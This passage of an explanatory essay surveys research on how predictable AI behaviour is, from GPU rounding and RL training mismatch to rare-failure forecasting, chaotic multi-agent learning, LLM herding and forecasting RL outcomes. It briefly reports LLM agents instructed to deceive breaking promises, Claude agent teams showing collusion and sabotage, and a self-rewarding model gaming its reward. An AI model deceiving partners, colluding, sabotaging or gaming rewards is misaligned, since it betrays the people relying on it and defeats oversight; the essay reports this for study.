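This fix doesn't carry over from one type of GPU to another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which a model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 per cent across 12 hardware and software set-ups. One remedy is to calculate with more digits, which makes flipped tokens rare but slows the model down. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order in which numbers are added in the network's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Those layers then gave identical results on three generations of GPU,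 and the model ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than with the extra digits.

Some of the apparent randomness in the tests came from a change in the prompt. One model's standard prompt contained the current date, so when testing ran past midnight, later runs used a different prompt from earlier ones. This alone could make more than a third of the answers differ.

Rounding usually matters little for a single answer, because most chatbots are designed to choose their tokens partly at random. Exact repeatability lets engineers replay a failure and check a repair, but it doesn't let them predict what a system will do before they run it.

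### When two programs disagree about one model

Rounding can do more damage during reinforcement learning. Companies commonly generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and calculate the weight changes with another. Both load the same weights, but their arithmetic rounds differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The second program therefore calculates weight changes for a slightly different policy from the one that generated the rollouts.

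*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated this effect by comparing a standard rollout program with one that matched the training program digit for digit. With the standard program, a 30-billion-parameter model improved for about 280 steps before its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matched program, the model kept improving and reached 0.753. In a smaller model, the average disagreement per token was tiny, but for a few tokens one program's probability was almost 2.7 times the other's.

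The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities. This is right on average, but a few enormous ratios can dominate the sum, which makes averaging less effective at reducing noise. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem worst in "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A small rounding difference can send the token to a different sub-network, and the two programs may then disagree sharply. In one such model, full correction raised the upper limit on the update's squared error more than twentyfold. By that measure, the learner would need over 20 times as many tokens to bring the limit back to its uncorrected level.

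Engineers therefore usually cap the ratios, which takes almost no extra computing but introduces a small bias. They can also record which sub-networks each token used and replay those choices in training, or, as *FP8-RL* (2026) notes, switch both programs to a 16-bit format with finer rounding. Matching the programs exactly removes the disagreement but slows the rollouts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows with gradient noise as training proceeds. Its method lowers the learning rate when the model's answers suddenly get longer, which it found to be a reliable early warning of instability. So engineers can avoid this kind of collapse, and they may get a warning before it happens.

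### Rare events

Pooling the results of many runs makes their average steadier, but more runs also give rare events more chances to happen. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of a million, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one incident in a million runs is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. In ten million runs it is 99.995 per cent. The total for ten million runs is fairly predictable, at around ten incidents, give or take three, but we can't predict which runs they will occur in. A test of 1,000 runs would miss the problem 99.9 per cent of the time.

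Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate such risks from small tests in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved. But each query also has an "elicitation probability" *q*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour, and this can be measured even when it is far below 1. The method has four steps:

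1. Measure *q* for each of a few hundred test queries.
2. Convert each *q* into a score, −ln(−ln *q*), which rises as *q* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. It implies that −ln *q* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. As an invented example, suppose −ln *q* is 12 for the worst of 100 queries and 9 for the worst of 1,000, so *q* rises from about 1 in 163,000 to 1 in 8,100. The factor is then 0.75. After two more tenfold increases, the worst of 100,000 queries should have a −ln *q* of about 5.1, or a *q* of about 1 in 160.

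Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the figure was 72 per cent. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28 per cent must have been off by at least three and a half powers of ten on average. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 per cent of the time.

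These forecasts extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as were tested, whereas popular models answer billions of queries a day. They also relied on the assumption that real queries resemble the test queries. That assumption is fragile because innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

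The same work reduced the number of samples needed to measure *q* by a factor of 10 to 20, compared with repeatedly sampling the original model. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered version, and then reweighted the results to recover the original model's rate. Such measurements are needed because harmful answers that a single test misses can appear over many samples. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it always picked its most probable token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

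*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI addresses the problem of unrealistic test queries by replaying real conversations with a new model before release. According to AlgeriaTech, the method's estimates of how often the model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and by a factor of about ten in the worst cases. The method can't reliably detect behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 5,000 times.

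Developers may also be able to make rare failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains a model so that its performance on a few tasks accurately predicts its worst performance on many. This differs from making the worst case less severe, and developers would presumably want both.

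## What happens when many learners adapt to one another?

Pooling works because the copies share one policy and one unchanging task. When separate learners affect one another's rewards, each learner's environment changes as the others learn. The old argument is strongest here, because the outcome can be chaotic even after averaging removes all the randomness.

Suppose the two-button learner, now called Alice, plays against a second one, Bob. Alice earns a point when both press the same side, and Bob earns a point when they press different sides. Let *p* and *q* be their probabilities of pressing left. Under the learning rule used so far, Alice's *D* changes on average by 4*p*(1 − *p*)(*q* − 0.5) per round and Bob's by −4*q*(1 − *q*)(*p* − 0.5). Alice therefore drifts towards the side Bob favours, while Bob drifts away from the side Alice favours. If both start by leaning left, Bob moves to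 the right, Alice follows him, Bob moves back to the left, and the cycle repeats. Replacing each learner with a million pooled copies would make the movement smoother but would not stop the cycling.

### Two players with fifty moves each

A chase between two learners with two buttons is easy to predict. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) studied games with many possible moves. They gave Alice and Bob 50 moves each, drew the payoffs for every pair of moves at random from a bell curve, and kept those payoffs fixed while the players learned.

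Alice keeps a score *Q*ᵢ for each move *i*. In each round she does two things:

1. She lets the old scores fade and adds new evidence: *Q*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − α)*Q*ᵢ(*t*) + Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ(*t*). Here *y*ⱼ is the probability that Bob plays move *j*, and Πᵢⱼ is Alice's payoff when she plays *i* and he plays *j*. The sum is what move *i* would earn on average against Bob's current policy.
2. She turns the scores into probabilities: *x*ᵢ = e^(β*Q*ᵢ)/Σₖ e^(β*Q*ₖ). Moves with higher scores become more likely.

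Bob does the same with his own payoffs. The number α is the rate of memory loss. If α is 0, an old payoff counts as much as a recent one, and if α is 0.01, a payoff's weight halves about every 69 rounds. The number β sets how strongly a player reacts to a difference in scores.

A player with a longer memory reacts more strongly, because small advantages add up over time. If Bob never changed his policy, Alice's score for each move would level off at its average payoff divided by α, so her preferences would depend on the payoffs multiplied by β/α. When α and β are both small, only the ratio α/β matters for whether play settles.

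The other important quantity, Γ (gamma), measures how far the players' interests are opposed. At Γ = −1, Bob loses whatever Alice wins, and at Γ = 0, their payoffs are unrelated.

Galla and Farmer found that learners usually settle on fixed policies when their memories are short and their interests are almost perfectly opposed. When memories are long and payoffs are closer to unrelated, the policies cycle or become chaotic. The most complicated motion appeared with very long memories and moderately opposed interests, at a payoff correlation (Γ) of about −0.6, and they could not explain why. In one such case, a move's probability could be as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then suddenly become high. Some games also looked chaotic for a long time before settling on fixed policies, so watching a game for a while doesn't always show how it will end.

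The players responded to each other's exact probabilities, as if they played so many rounds between adjustments that luck averaged out completely, so none of this came from chance.

An observer can still forecast some of this motion by extending a cycle or, in mildly complicated chaos, by looking for past episodes that resemble the present one. But describing the policies of two players with 50 moves each takes 98 independent numbers, and when the chaos involves many of these, no realistic amount of past data is enough. Galla and Farmer conjectured that in some games every learning method would run into this problem.

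They could, however, predict which kind of behaviour to expect. Their calculations show roughly which values of α/β and Γ lead to settled play and which lead to more complicated behaviour. An engineer can similarly predict that water in a pipe will become turbulent without being able to predict the path of any drop.

### Adding more players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to any number of players, *p*. When payoffs are unrelated and each player has a very large number of moves, they found that learning settles only if

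α/β > √(e(*p* − 1)),

where e is about 2.718. Two players need a ratio above 1.65, and 101 players need one above 16.5. Put the other way round, if the ratio is 10, learning can settle with 37 players but not with 38. Whatever the rate of forgetting, some number of players is too many. As the number of players grows without limit, the region of stable learning shrinks to nothing.

Extra players can also make play chaotic in games where the payoffs add up to zero. With two players (Γ = −1), any memory loss makes play settle, but with three or more, chaos occurs over a range of memory lengths.

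If the players' interests are aligned and their memories are long, their policies do settle. But the game has many possible stable outcomes, and the one the players reach depends on where they started, so their final policies are hard to predict. Adding players widens the range of conditions in which this happens.

The evidence for large groups is mostly mathematical. A game with ten players and ten moves each has a hundred billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues simulated at most five players, with four moves each. In those small games, the formula somewhat overstated the instability. The formula matched the simulations better when they gave two players more moves, as it should if it is exact only for very large games.

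A bigger reservation is that the model's games are unlike most real situations. Their payoffs have no pattern, and each player's payoff depends on the exact combination of moves that all the others make. In real traffic, a driver's delay depends on how many cars take the same road, but hardly on who is in them, and drivers in another city have no effect.

### Who affects whom

*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) studies learners in a network, where each interacts only with its neighbours instead of with everyone. A learner plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and adds up the rewards. The payoffs are still random. The learners use a form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, with an exploration rate *T*. A higher *T* makes a learner try apparently worse moves more often. In the equations, *T* appears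 exactly where α/β did in the earlier model, so exploring more has the same steadying effect as forgetting faster.

Their condition for stability depends on the number of neighbours per learner, not the total number of learners. On a ring, each learner has two neighbours however large the ring is, so engineers could add learners without limit and still meet the condition. In a fully connected network, each new learner becomes a neighbour of all the others, so adding learners makes stability harder to achieve, as Sanders and colleagues found.

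Simulations agreed with this. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 50 learners, an exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough for play to settle when the learners were connected in a ring, but a much higher rate was needed when every learner was connected to every other. In random games with 50 moves, adding learners to a ring did not change how much exploration they needed. Hussain and Belardinelli stopped each run after 75,000 rounds, so they may have counted some slow games as ones that never settle. Games that failed to settle may also have been cycling, which is easier to predict than chaos.

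*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) also removed the assumption of random payoffs. It proved that Q-learning in any such network settles on a single set of policies if each learner's exploration rate is greater than δ times its number of neighbours. Here δ is the most that one neighbour can change the reward of any of the learner's moves by switching moves. If δ is 1, a rate above 2 guarantees stability on a ring of any size, while 50 fully connected learners need a rate above 49 for the same guarantee.

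The more learners explore to secure this guarantee, the less they favour better moves. At *T* = 2, a learner plays a move worth one extra point about 1.65 times as often as the alternative. At *T* = 49, it plays the better move only 2 per cent more often, which is close to choosing at random. Rewards add up over neighbours, so gaps between moves may be wider in a dense network, but learners who all affect one another can still lose much of the benefit of what they have learned by exploring enough to be stable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so lower exploration rates may work in practice. If every pair of neighbours has exactly opposed interests, any positive rate is enough in any network.

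### Forgetting and averages in a traffic game

Simple payoffs don't rule out chaos either. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, review a well-known example with only two moves. A large population of drivers chooses between two roads, and each road gets slower as more drivers take it. If *x* is the share of drivers on the first road, the learning rule changes it to

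*x*/(*x* + (1 − *x*)e^(*a*(*x* − *b*))).

Here *b* is the share of drivers on the first road at which both roads are equally slow, and *a* measures how strongly the population reacts. It grows with both the number of drivers and their learning rate. The share settles at *b* if *a* is at most 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)), which is about 8.3 when *b* is 60 per cent. Above that limit, the drivers overreact. If *a* is 20, *b* is still 60 per cent and half the drivers start on the first road, the share on that road goes to 88 per cent, then 2.6 per cent, then 99.96 per cent, then 47 per cent. If *a* is large enough, the sequence can become chaotic.

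The average is still easy to predict. In the example, the first four shares average 60.2 per cent, close to the 60 per cent at which the roads are equally slow. This happens because each round adds *a*(*x* − *b*) to the logarithm of (1 − *x*)/*x*, which stays within bounds, so the deviations of *x* above and below *b* must cancel out in the long run. A planner could therefore forecast the average traffic on each road over a year but not tomorrow's traffic jam. The average may also matter little to the drivers, who spend much of their time all on the same road.

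*Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) showed that memory loss can also prevent chaos in this system when there are two roads and all the drivers learn in the same way. The paper left open whether this holds with mixed populations or more than two roads. In other games, a little forgetting may not prevent chaos. According to *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, chaos can occur in rock-paper-scissors even when both players forget, and it typically appears as they forget more slowly.

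Metaxas and Sapsis added a belief about the risk of a rare disaster on one road, which drivers update from experience. Under the same settings, the population could then end up in any of several long-run patterns, some steady, some cyclic and some chaotic, depending on where it started. The starting points that led to different patterns were closely intermingled, so a small error in the starting point could make a forecast wrong about the kind of behaviour as well as its details. The long-run average still converged to the equilibrium.

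### Neural networks that learn together

These models describe learners that choose among a few moves, and they usually leave out noise. Modern systems use neural networks, whose updates are noisy. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) gives each network its own equation, in which the network's next weights depend on its current weights, chance, and recent experience that the other networks helped to produce.

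Developers who train several networks together often see sudden changes in performance, oscillations, and different outcomes from runs with identical settings. Rudd-Jones and colleagues point out that the usual theory averages over an infinite population and leaves out noise, so its predictions may not match what individual networks do. Learning has been proven to settle only under restrictive assumptions, such as perfectly opposed interests. Rudd-Jones and colleagues therefore propose measuring stability and sensitivity directly from training runs. This could show which settings keep a system steady, but only after developers have run the training.

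Systems in which many learners adapt to one another have become very good at competitive video games. Learning can improve the players' results even when their policies never settle, much as average traffic is predictable even though each day's traffic is not.

### Language-model agents that copy one another

Most groups of AI agents in use today consist of language models whose weights stay fixed while they work, so the equations for mutual learning don't directly apply to them. But the agents still influence one another through what they write and read, so the effects of early accidents can grow.

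Hashemi, Ji and colleagues measured this effect in October 2026 in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted the Music Lab experiment, in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people download unfamiliar songs in several separate online "worlds". In the new version, each agent chose four titles from a list of 48 newly generated songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each agent had a different invented age, country and taste in music, and acted only once.

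Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 models separately and created 17 worlds for each:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no information about other agents' choices.
- In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, they saw how many recommendations each song had received so far.
- In eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, they saw the same counts, and the most recommended songs came first in the list.

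Every world started from zero, so if the songs' own appeal decided the results, the eight worlds in a group would end up much alike. The measure of unpredictability, *U*, is the average difference between pairs of worlds in a song's share of all recommendations, averaged over the 48 songs.

Across the 13 models, *U* averaged 0.0239 under strong influence and 0.00278 when the agents chose independently, the latter measured by comparing random halves of the independent world. These numbers look small because there are 48 songs, so the average share is only 2.1 per cent. Under strong influence, the typical difference in a song's share between worlds was 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than the average share. If each world had given all its recommendations to a different song, *U* would have been 0.0417.

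Sampling noise was not the main cause. When Hashemi and colleagues made eight of the models choose their words less randomly, *U* under strong influence rose slightly, from 0.0292 to 0.0306. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average *U* for all 13 models only to 0.0201.

The first few agents largely decided the outcome. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the correlation between songs' shares among the first 30 agents and among the later ones was 0.998 under strong influence. The correlation with the shares in the independent world was only 0.118. For GPT-5, the figures were much closer, at 0.889 and 0.815. An observer could have named the winning songs with confidence after the first 30 of a Gemma world's 720 agents had acted, but not before that world began. This resembles the games with aligned interests, where learners settle on an outcome that depends on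 how they started. In a chaotic system, by contrast, forecasts get worse the further ahead they extend.

People were also less predictable when they could see one another's choices, but their mistakes tended to shrink over time. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with social influence, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the models, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. A longer experiment might have shown some correction.

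The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending lyrics. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model did the same task. The eight models without step-by-step reasoning were nearly twice as unpredictable as the five with it, and more than twice as unpredictable as people. Three reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell slightly below the human level of unpredictability under strong influence, but all 13 models exceeded it under weak influence. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability also tended to be less affected. Stronger models may therefore follow one another less on simple tasks like this one, but these agents could not argue with one another and had nothing to gain from agreeing.

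In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), two copies of Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The experimenters reversed one in ten of the agents' choices at random. In one game where the agents could not exchange messages, one betrayed the other to test it. Both then retaliated, but at different times, so one returned to cooperation just as the other took revenge. By round 20, both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they betrayed each other until the end.

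Messages helped agents recover from such accidents. When agents with no instructions to be kind or deceptive could explain themselves, their chance of returning to cooperation after a mutual betrayal rose from 9 to 22 per cent. But agents told to deceive broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, messages raised a lone deceiver's earnings from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round and lowered those of its three well-meaning partners. More communication makes a group easier to steer, including for a dishonest member.

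### Teams of agents in practice

Companies already run large teams of agents on real projects. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents sharing one body of code without active human intervention. They produced a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. It could build the core of the Linux operating system. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents has since reproduced such a proof, using general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls.

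A team of 1,000 agents succeeded, which suggests that large numbers alone do not make a group unpredictable. The way these teams share their work probably explains much of their success. In the September project, the agents worked through a platform called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build it, the platform arranges mathematical statements in a single tree linked by proofs. An agent can work on one statement without following the others' work, so it depends directly on only a small part of the whole. The team is therefore closer to a sparse network than to a crowd in which everyone affects everyone.

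The proofs were also in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A false proof fails this check however many agents believe it, whereas a popular song in Hashemi's experiment attracted more recommendations merely because it was popular. Agents could still choose the wrong statement to prove, which would make even a correct proof useless, so they also checked one another's statements. People could trust the finished proof without predicting which of the 29,500 intermediate theorems an agent would prove next.

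Many tasks have no such checker. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, and warns that quirks that are harmless in single agents might add up to unwanted results for the group. Agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and clear answers. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and nobody in charge. That arrangement is also the closest to the games in which learning fails to settle.

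## How far can the outcome of a reinforcement-learning run be forecast?

A company about to train a model by reinforcement learning wants to know how well the model will score and which traits it will pick up. Forecasts of scores are now fairly good once the run has begun, as long as it stays stable. Forecasts of traits are newer and mostly predict only the direction of change.

### The same settings with different seeds

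Even the scores used to be hard to forecast, because they depended on chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed by a statistically significant amount, as if they had come from different methods. Researchers at the time often compared algorithms on five runs or fewer, so some published improvements may have been due to luck.

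Language models seem to vary less, at least in their scores. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems three times with the same recipe. For each run they estimated the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) that the model would eventually reach, and the estimates agreed to within about 2 percentage points either way. This is probably helped by starting every run from the same pre-trained network, whereas Henderson's robots started from random weights, and by pooling 768 answers in each update.

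A short test can exaggerate the differences between seeds. Khatri and colleagues scored their model on 1,000 problems with 16 attempts at each, so chance variation in individual answers adds an error of at most about 0.4 points. On a contest with 30 problems and one attempt at each, a model that solves 60 per cent on average can easily score 9 points above or below that average.

### S-shaped curves

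Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the end of a long training run from its beginning. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and found that the pass rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

Here *C* is the amount of computing used so far, *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *M* is the value of *C* at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

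In an invented example, a model starts at 30 per cent and has a ceiling of 60 per cent, with *M* = 4,000 GPU-hours and *B* = 1. It reaches 45 per cent after 4,000 hours, 50 per cent after 8,000 and about 59 per cent after 100,000. A second recipe also starts at 30 per cent and makes half its gain in only 2,000 hours, but its ceiling is 50 per cent. The two are level at 40 per cent after 2,000 hours, and by 100,000 hours the second is about 9 points behind. An engineer who compared them only in short runs could easily pick the one with the lower ceiling.

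Khatri and colleagues saw real recipes switch rank in this way. Many popular adjustments mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the final layer, which reduces the rounding mismatch between the rollout and training programs, raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent.

To test the curve, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continued the run to 100,000. The measured pass rates stayed close to the extrapolated curve. They also stayed close for a larger mixture-of-experts model, where the curve was extended from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These forecasts reached two to three times as far as the data behind them. That saves a lot of money on a large run, but a substantial part of the run must be completed before the forecast can be made. The fits also left out roughly the first 1,500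 GPU-hours, when the scores did not yet follow the curve.

The forecasts had two other limitations. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, although scores on a separate mathematics contest also rose steadily. The curve also works only for runs that stay stable. Some recipes broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and the formula cannot predict this.

A good fit does not show that the formula is right, either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler rule, in which every doubling of computing power adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, with an average *R*² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The invented model from before shows how this can happen:

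| GPU-hours | S-curve | Equal gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 16,000 | 54% | 55% |
| 32,000 | 57% | 60% |
| 128,000 | 59% | 70% |

Someone with data up to 8,000 hours could not tell the rules apart. The rules' predictions differ by one point at 16,000 hours and by eleven points at 128,000. In the real experiments, forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the computing power for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning, where training was noisier. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* adds that scores usually level off so late that most researchers never train long enough to see it, so they would have to guess the ceiling.

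### Almost a straight line through the weights

The weights seem to follow a surprisingly simple path during reinforcement learning, which smooth scores alone would not guarantee. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning. A network's weights form grids of numbers called matrices, and training adds a grid of changes to each. Any grid is a sum of simple pieces, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For example, the column (2, 3) times the row (1, 2) gives a grid with the rows (2, 4) and (3, 6). A grid that needs only one such piece has rank 1. About 8,000 numbers are enough to describe a rank-1 change to a 4,000 by 4,000 grid, whereas an arbitrary change takes 16 million.

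Cai and colleagues kept only the largest piece of each change, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the original model. On average, the resulting model kept 99.17 per cent of the fully trained model's performance on reasoning tests. They describe this as more than 99 per cent of the gain, but their measure is a ratio of accuracies, which gives a slightly higher figure. If training had raised a model from 50 to 60 per cent, a ratio of 99.17 per cent would mean a score of 59.5, or 95 per cent of the gain, which is still remarkable for one piece per grid.

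The largest piece also moved in almost a straight line during training. A linear formula relating its direction to the model's accuracy had an average *R*² of 0.914. Forecasts of its later position from early checkpoints (saved copies of the model) were off by less than 5 per cent on average. Cai and colleagues skipped part of the training by extending the line from an early stretch, and reached more than 96 per cent of the final reasoning performance up to 2.5 times faster.

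Neither pattern appeared when the same models learned by imitating worked answers. Trial and error produced the simpler change, which is the opposite of what the old argument would suggest. Imitation moved the models' weights ten to a hundred times as far, which may be one reason for the difference.

The finding covers only what reasoning tests measure. The largest piece could account for a model's mathematical ability while the pieces that Cai and colleagues discarded account for some of its honesty or dishonesty. The finding also doesn't give the direction before a run begins, because the line has to come from the early part of that run. The straight line was clearer in some parts of the network than in others, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters.

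### Signs of collapse

Sometimes the score falls during training and never recovers. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, provoked such a failure by briefly but sharply raising the learning rate while a simulated cheetah was learning to run. The policy collapsed permanently under PPO but kept learning under SAC and TD3, two other common algorithms. All three had similar scores before the disturbance, so no one could have predicted from those scores which one would collapse.

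Zhang and colleagues then looked for earlier signs of collapse. They condensed many internal measurements, such as gradient size and optimiser state, into a few numbers. In runs that later collapsed, these numbers drifted out of their normal range before the score fell. No single measurement reliably gave a sign.

However, they found the drift by working backwards from collapses, and they avoid calling it a forecast. Their study also does not show how often the drift would raise a false alarm in a healthy run. *Beyond Precision* used a sudden lengthening of answers as a cue to lower the learning rate, which is closer to a working alarm, though for a narrower kind of failure.

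Collapse is expensive but easy to notice, and engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint, as Google's did when training of its language model PaLM diverged. A change in a model's traits is easier to miss because it may not lower the score.

### How a rare behaviour takes over

Biologists describe the spread of a successful variant with the replicator equation, and it also serves as a simple model of how training spreads a behaviour. Let *x* be the share of rollouts that show the behaviour and *s* its reward advantage over its rival. Then *x* changes at the rate

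*s* *x*(1 − *x*).

Equivalently, the odds, *x*/(1 − *x*), grow by a factor of e^*s* at every step. Suppose a behaviour starts at 1 per cent and has an advantage of 0.1 per step. Its odds are 1 to 99, so it overtakes its rival after ln(99)/0.1, or about 46 steps. If it starts at 0.01 per cent, its odds are 1 to 9,999 and it needs about 92 steps.

The behaviour's takeover would look sudden to an observer, even though its advantage never changed. It starts at 0.01 per cent and is still at only 1 per cent after 46 steps, when a test with 20 rollouts would probably miss it. At step 115 it makes up 91 per cent.

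Training can only reward what the model does, so a behaviour that the model has no chance of producing will stay absent. Very rare behaviours have the same problem in practice. If each update uses 1,000 rollouts, a behaviour that occurs in 0.01 per cent of rollouts will be missing from about nine updates in ten. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* builds on this to propose that developers may be able to influence a model's traits by shaping what it tries as well as by choosing the reward, since what it tries determines which behaviours can be rewarded.

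How much a low starting chance of pressing the better button slows learning depends on the learning rule. The two-button learner adjusts very slowly when it almost never presses that button. On average, it would need about 135 presses to raise the chance from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, but about 12,500 if it started at 0.01 per cent. Under the replicator equation, starting at the lower figure only doubles the time. A forecaster who knew the rewards exactly but assumed the wrong rule could be badly wrong about the timing.

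### Path dependence

The same equation shows why a run's early history can decide its outcome. Suppose two new behaviours earn equal rewards, and more than the model's old behaviour does. One starts at 1 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent. Because their rewards are equal, their ratio stays at ten to one as the old behaviour disappears, so they end up at about 91 and 9 per cent.

Under the two-button learner's rule, the more common behaviour would pull further ahead because the learner practises it more often. An early lucky streak can have lasting effects, since it raises the share of whichever behaviour benefited. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics and examines how a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect the outcome.

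A behaviour with a higher reward can remain less common than a worse one if training stops too soon. Suppose one behaviour starts at 1 per cent with an advantage of 0.1 over the old behaviour, and a better one starts at 0.01 per cent with an advantage of 0.12. The better one gains on the other at a rate of only 0.02 per step, so it needs about 230 steps to catch up. After 200 steps, the worse behaviour would still be more common.

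Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, gives an example of runs diverging. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, for 600 steps on questions mostly about itself, such as whether it has feelings. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, and Zhong gave it no criteria. Zhong used two versions of the reward request and ran 30 seeds of each. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

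No two trained models ended up quite alike. One expressed bliss, another expressed loyalty to the Party, and another wrote strings of hyphenated words. One praised its own draft as worthy of full marks, which is a way of gaming the reward. The original model always called itself Qwen, but some trained models claimed other identities, including "the Guardian Angel of China". The original also always denied having feelings, but many trained models claimed to have them. Some of these, however, said yes to almost any question.

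Zhong calls this a toy project, and it is close to the hardest case to forecast, because nothing outside the model determined which answers earned a high reward. In Khatri's runs, a fixed check on the answer pushed every seed towards the same pass rate. Most training falls between these extremes. For example, a company may reward correct code but not specify how the model should think about its users. Chance can then affect how the model thinks about users more than it affects the coding score.

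### Forecasting traits from the training data

When the training data are fixed, developers can look in them for signs of how training will change a model. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage in which a model learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. By comparing the model's internal activity on the two kinds of answer, they predicted how its values would change without running the training. The rank correlation between their predictions and the real changes was 0.741, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

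That is a good result for a forecast made entirely in advance. Reinforcement learning doesn't allow quite the same approach, because the model generates its own training data during training. A forecaster could analyse the first rollouts, but they may contain few examples of a behaviour that later becomes common.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

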